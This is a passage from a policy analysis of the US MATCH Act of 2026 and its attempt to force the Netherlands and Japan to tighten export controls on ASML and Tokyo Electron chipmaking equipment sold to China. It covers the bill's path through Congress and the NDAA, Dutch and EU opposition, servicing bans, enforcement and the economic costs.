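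Baumgartner's new text has some apparent inconsistencies. It gives the allies 240 days to match the controls, but requires a report at 180 days certifying that exports to the covered factories already need a US or allied license. It also states that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allied rules do not match in practice. This clause seems intended to protect American companies from restrictions that their competitors escape, but it fits poorly with the separate order to tighten US rules whatever the allies do.

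Before the final vote, the committee adopted another amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote, according to its markup summary. The approved bill may therefore differ from the substitute, possibly including on the longer deadline. ChinaTalk, writing after the markup, still reported a 150-day deadline for the allies.

### How the Senate bill differs

ChinaTalk found the House and Senate bills identical in substance and different mainly in tone. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), for example, calls a diplomatic agreement, supported by "positive incentives", the best and most sustainable route to alignment.

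The bills also differ in what triggers US control. Under the House bill as introduced, a failure to certify that all the allies comply is enough. The Senate bill works country by country. Before the United States can act against the Netherlands, officials must certify that the Dutch have not adopted the controls, that American diplomats have exhausted the available channels without success, and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. This would spare Japan the consequences of a Dutch refusal. It would also give a reluctant administration more room to avoid acting, since it could decline to make the finding about delay. But it would then have trouble meeting its duty to certify one outcome or the other.

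Under the Senate bill, China has caught up in a type of machine when advanced chipmakers outside the adversary countries would be just as willing to use the Chinese tool in mass production, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. A Chinese lithography machine that worked only in a laboratory, or that only SMIC bought because it had no alternative, would not meet this test, and export controls would still apply to ASML's version.

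### A bill for coordination

At the same markup, the committee voted 44 to 0 to approve H.R. 6058, which provides for "multilateral semiconductor technology supply chain coordination", according to the committee's summary. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who also cosponsored the MATCH Act, introduced the bill. Forty-four members also voted on the MATCH Act, so the eight who opposed it presumably supported H.R. 6058. The committee was somewhat more united on working with allies than on compelling them. Only two of the 22 bills it approved that day drew more votes against than the MATCH Act.

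The committee also voted 43 to 0 for a bill that would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how well US semiconductor controls on China have worked. Such a report might have helped members decide how far to extend the controls, but they approved the extension the same day, without waiting for it.

### Into the defense bill

By July, supporters had found a way to avoid separate votes on the MATCH Act in each chamber. Senators planned to put it in the manager's amendment to the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2027, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill agree on before debate. This one would also include two bills on AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China,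 and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips abroad.

The plan stalled with the defense bill. Democrats voted against opening debate, citing the Iran war and the cost of the package, and on July 23 the Senate withdrew the motion to take up the bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senators could not adopt the manager's amendment without a floor debate. The remaining route was the compromise text that leaders of the two chambers negotiate at the end of the year.

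Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the three bills for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate version of the MATCH Act had been in his committee since April. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

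Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Senators questioned Huang about compliance with export controls, and he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The timing suggests that the smuggling affair helped the package advance. Smuggling is a better reason to track chips than to restrict Dutch lithography machines, but the MATCH Act benefited from being in the same package as the other two bills.

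Faisal reports that negotiators also softened the servicing rules, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. The April substitute already contained this change. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported on April 17 that the revised bill would no longer automatically deny servicing licenses. By December, the softer rule appeared to have survived negotiations with the Senate, whose own bill had kept the policy of denial.

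How much softer the substitute is on servicing depends on how BIS would review license applications. The substitute sets no explicit policy for servicing, but it requires officials to certify each year that applications for servicing licenses "are reviewed under the same standard", immediately after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. If "the same standard" means that presumption, BIS would refuse most servicing too. But the phrase may only require the United States and its allies to treat applications alike, in which case they could agree to approve routine maintenance. The final text could settle the question, but negotiators had not released it when Faisal wrote on December 4. He gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, which would restore the original bill's deadline.

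The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a senior European official said the White House responded to the EU's concerns only by saying that Congress was acting on its own initiative. Putting the measure in the NDAA makes a veto less likely, because President Trump would have to reject the whole defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

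The administration might find the bill convenient. ChinaTalk argued that if Congress imposed the controls, American negotiators could tell Beijing that the decision was not theirs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had welcomed another measure for that reason, saying he was "happy to refer things to the Hill". But ChinaTalk also expected the administration to try to bargain over how strictly it enforced the act. A servicing license without a fixed review policy would give it some room to do so, because BIS could approve or refuse ASML's applications as relations with China changed.

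## The case for compulsion and the objections to it

The argument for compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls needs five premises:

1. China cannot soon replace the machines it buys from them.
2. Allied sales and servicing sustain China's production of advanced chips.
3. Diplomacy alone will not close the gap.
4. The United States can enforce its rules on foreign machines.
5. The gains exceed the costs.

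The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If China could soon build its own machines, for example, the allies would lose a market and delay China only briefly.

### Replacing the machines

Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in April that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quotes the remark and disputes it. Taken literally, the claim is too broad. Naura, a Chinese maker of etching and deposition machines, rose from eighth to fifth among the world's equipment makers between 2022 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). TrendForce reported in February that Naura was mass-producing etching machines for 28-nanometer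 chips and that AMEC, also Chinese, was testing a 14-nanometer one at SMIC. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition technology is at or near the level advanced chips require, though the machines may be slower and too few to replace foreign ones quickly.

China's own production of lithography machines meets only about 1 percent of its needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, which criticizes the MATCH Act. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine, and Chinese engineers have built a prototype EUV machine with parts from older ASML systems. Beijing wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but TrendForce reported that Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Even then, China would need to build many such machines and make them reliable, so Mast is probably right about lithography for the next few years. American Affairs (2026) argues that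 the "era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment has already arrived, but that describes the rest of the market much better than it describes lithography.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October that a cutoff would speed up the company's Chinese rivals, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Supporters of controls reply that Beijing has wanted its own equipment industry since at least 2015 and is already spending heavily on it, so new restrictions can hardly make it more determined.

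That reply covers the Chinese government but not the Chinese factories. A factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk production on an unproven machine, but a ban would remove that option. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report on chipmaking equipment by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says that Chinese toolmakers cannot succeed without many customers and constant feedback from those customers' engineers. The report predicts that broad controls would leave the toolmakers with fewer customers, but existing factories would still need machines and would have no other suppliers.

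Some of this substitution is happening anyway. In December 2025 China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic makers, according to CSIS. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026) reports that the five largest Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China fell 10 percent in their latest financial year, the first such decline. It cites Nikkei Asia, which attributed the decline to Beijing's support for local companies. ASML's warning is therefore most convincing for etching and deposition equipment, where factories can switch suppliers, and weaker for ASML's own machines, which have few alternatives so far.

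### What the allies supply

The House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and found that China spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in fiscal 2024. That was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than China spent in 2022.

The $38 billion is a poor measure of the gap between US and allied controls because it includes American sales and machines for older chips. The three American companies still earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, citing Nikkei Asia. A better measure is sales to Chinese companies already on a US restriction list when the sales were made. In 2024, the three American toolmakers sold $786 million to such companies, while Tokyo Electron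 sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. From 2022 to 2024, the American companies' sales to such companies fell 56 percent, while the combined sales of Tokyo Electron and ASML to them more than tripled.

The foreign companies' $4.2 billion is about 11 percent of the $38 billion. These sales were not necessarily illegal or even subject to a license, and early figures for 2025 suggested that they had declined. But foreign companies did sell more to restricted buyers as American companies sold less.

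The dependence is clearest in immersion machines. China bought 26 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in fiscal 2022 and 70 percent in 2024. After the Dutch restricted newer models in 2023, Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled within a year. The buyers said they wanted these machines to make older chips, but they can also make 7-nanometer ones.

It is uncertain how many advanced chips China makes with its DUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimated that the country's several hundred machines could print millions of high-end chips in 2026, but that is an estimate of capacity rather than output. The US government put Huawei's 2025 production of AI chips at no more than 200,000, a figure the House Select Committee on the CCP quoted, though one outside analysis put it at 800,000.

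A ban on new machines might take years to have much effect. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. Restricting servicing would therefore have a more immediate effect. Chris McGuire, an export control expert, told the Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2025 that allied servicing and parts help China keep its advanced machines running. McGuire (2025) also said that existing controls had slowed China, though not enough.

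The best-known estimate of a servicing ban's effect comes from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper argues that ending ASML's maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion machines "in just a year". The evidence for this estimate is thin. An unnamed manufacturing expert said that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months, so they would miss roughly two visits in a year. The paper gives no failure rates, does not define "significantly", and assumes that only ASML can do the work.

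ChinaTalk disputes that assumption. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, often through subcontractors, and those engineers could move to the factories for higher pay. Parts are harder to replace than engineers, but Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorized vendors already copy other components. But some specialized work requires engineers from abroad, and ASML's lenses and mirrors come only from Zeiss. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs* reports that SMIC has also suffered yield losses linked to maintenance.

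A gradual decline in output seems more likely than a general shutdown after 12 months. Local engineers could keep many machines running, perhaps by taking parts from others, though the most demanding production lines would suffer first. CNAS also notes that China has few expert lithography engineers, and that those repairing old machines would not be building new ones. This point does not depend on CNAS's one-year estimate.

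### The limits of diplomacy

Three years of talks have not stopped allied companies from servicing chipmaking equipment in China. In October 2024 the leaders of the Select Committee, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote privately to the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls would lose their effect if updating them took a year or more. In August 2026 Washington was preparing to press the Dutch for a near-total ban on ASML's equipment sales to China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026), which cites the Dutch news outlet NU.nl.

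The American effort has also had problems. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, reduced staff contact with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. Washington has also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That makes it awkward to ask the Dutch to give up sales of the machines that make such chips. Recent diplomacy has failed, but this does not show that a better-staffed and more consistent effort would fail too.

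CSIS goes too far, though, in arguing that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control items beyond the Wassenaar list. Both did so in 2023.

The Dutch government mainly objects to Washington setting its export rules. In a statement to Politico quoted by Stanciuc, its foreign ministry says each country should set its own and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Unlike Washington, the Dutch government also prefers case-by-case licensing to blanket bans. On November 26, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

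Sjoerdsma's immediate aim was to get the act out of the US defense bill. He told parliament that linking it to the bill had made it much more likely to pass soon, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The next day, ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions. Sjoerdsma planned to raise the matter with EU trade ministers on November 30. That day, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed".

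Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who had called the bill "extremely unwise", announced his own appeal to Congress on December 4 (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington the following week (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

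Japan's government has been much quieter and appears to have taken no public position on the act, perhaps out of caution rather than agreement. In 2024 Chinese officials repeatedly warned Japan that they would retaliate if it tightened equipment controls, and Toyota privately told Tokyo that it feared losing access to critical minerals, according to TweakTown's *China*, relaying another outlet's report. Relations have worsened since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan.

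Supporters of compulsion can cite one precedent. The Netherlands listed ASML's older immersion machines only after the United States had claimed jurisdiction over them, so a credible threat may help negotiators. CNAS makes a similar case for keeping unilateral action in reserve. But a public deadline can also make a government less willing to agree. A minister who has told parliament that the country will not take orders would find it hard to adopt the American rules 150 days later.

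### Enforcement abroad

The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a broad legal claim over these machines. ASML also uses American parts in its maintenance work. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licenses to send items to its repair subsidiaries in China and to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. The House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed applications of this kind, and BIS had approved none of those it reviewed.

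ASML could try to replace the American parts in its machines. Gigaphoton of Japan, for example, makes light sources that compete with Cymer's. Switching would help a machine stay below the ordinary 25 percent threshold for American content, but the machine would still contain chips made with American tools, and those chips are enough to bring it under the foreign direct product rule. To escape that rule, ASML would need chips from a factory with no American equipment, and China is the country trying hardest to build such factories. Still, if European and Japanese companies avoided American suppliers wherever they could, Washington's practical leverage would shrink over time.

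The harshest penalty Washington could impose is to cut ASML off from American technology. That is hard to use because the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, depend on ASML's EUV machines, so fines are a more credible threat.

Companies may also face conflicting laws. China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If ASML refused to repair SMIC's machine because of a US order, it could be liable in China, where it has a repair center and many employees. European governments could also, in principle, forbid their companies to comply with US orders. They did so in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months.

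ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is imperfect because the United States has negotiated over chipmaking equipment for years and the Dutch have less at stake than Europe did in its energy supply. The Dutch motion also asked Brussels to publicly reject the American provisions, which is much milder than an order to disobey them.

Even if foreign companies complied, the result would depend on the White House. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an analysis for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Reiners (2026) notes that President Trump could leave the toughest provisions unenforced to protect relations with Xi. ASML would then keep its business for now but could lose it whenever American policy changed. The United States can probably make ASML stop work, but it has much less control over former ASML engineers inside a Chinese factory.

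### Gains and costs

ASML's dependence on China is falling. China provided 36 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2024. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports a share of 33 percent for 2025, though CSIS gives 27 percent, and says ASML forecast about 20 percent for 2026. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉.

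Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be almost €5 billion. The usual estimate of the service revenue at risk is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure presumably also includes lost machine sales.

The long-term loss could be smaller. When Peter Wennink ran ASML, he said that excluding China from growth "doesn't change the 2030 picture that much" because customers would build the factories elsewhere. His view is hard to reconcile with the company's current warnings, though a temporary drop in sales could still hurt ASML.

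Tokyo Electron depends more heavily on China, which accounted for 44 percent of its revenue in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). About a fifth of that came from companies already on US restriction lists, so losing those customers would cost it roughly 9 percent of its revenue.

Its American rivals, Applied Materials and Lam, have an obvious commercial interest in equal rules. But the MATCH Act would equalize the rules by tightening them, and American companies could lose some of the $19 billion they still earn in China.

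Chip buyers could also pay more. CSIS warns that degrading production at CXMT and YMTC would worsen a memory shortage that had already raised prices by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. AI data centers need large amounts of memory, so the act could make American AI systems more expensive even though it is meant to preserve America's lead in AI. South Korean memory makers might benefit from weaker Chinese rivals, but the act would also burden their factories in China, according to *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026).

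Chinese retaliation is a serious risk, even if its form is hard to predict. On April 7, China issued regulations authorizing countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. CEPA's analysis suggests that Beijing might make an example of the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. After the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, Chinese retaliation disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut factories in Mexico, according to CSIS.

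Japan is already under pressure from China over Taiwan. In September 2026, China began requiring importers of dichlorosilane from Japan, a chemical used in chipmaking, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Beijing called it an anti-dumping measure.

Analysts disagree about how much compulsion would damage alliances. ChinaTalk considers export rules a small grievance beside American threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO. CSIS thinks threats to invade a NATO ally have already made closer cooperation with Washington harder to defend in Dutch politics. Reiners expects that forcing Europe to copy US policy on China would backfire by strengthening anti-American and pro-Chinese figures in Europe. CSIS also argues that selling machines preserves leverage by keeping China dependent, but that leverage is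 of little use if the allies never exercise it. Moolenaar argues that China will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

The gains and costs would also fall on different countries. CNAS, which favors restrictions, acknowledges that allied toolmakers would lose sales while American chipmakers and AI companies benefited from weaker Chinese competition. It considers those losses modest compared with the danger of Chinese superiority in AI, but Dutch and Japanese officials may weigh them differently. The House Select Committee on the CCP suggested offering the allies lower tariffs and joint investment in the equipment industry. The MATCH Act as introduced does not require officials to offer such incentives.
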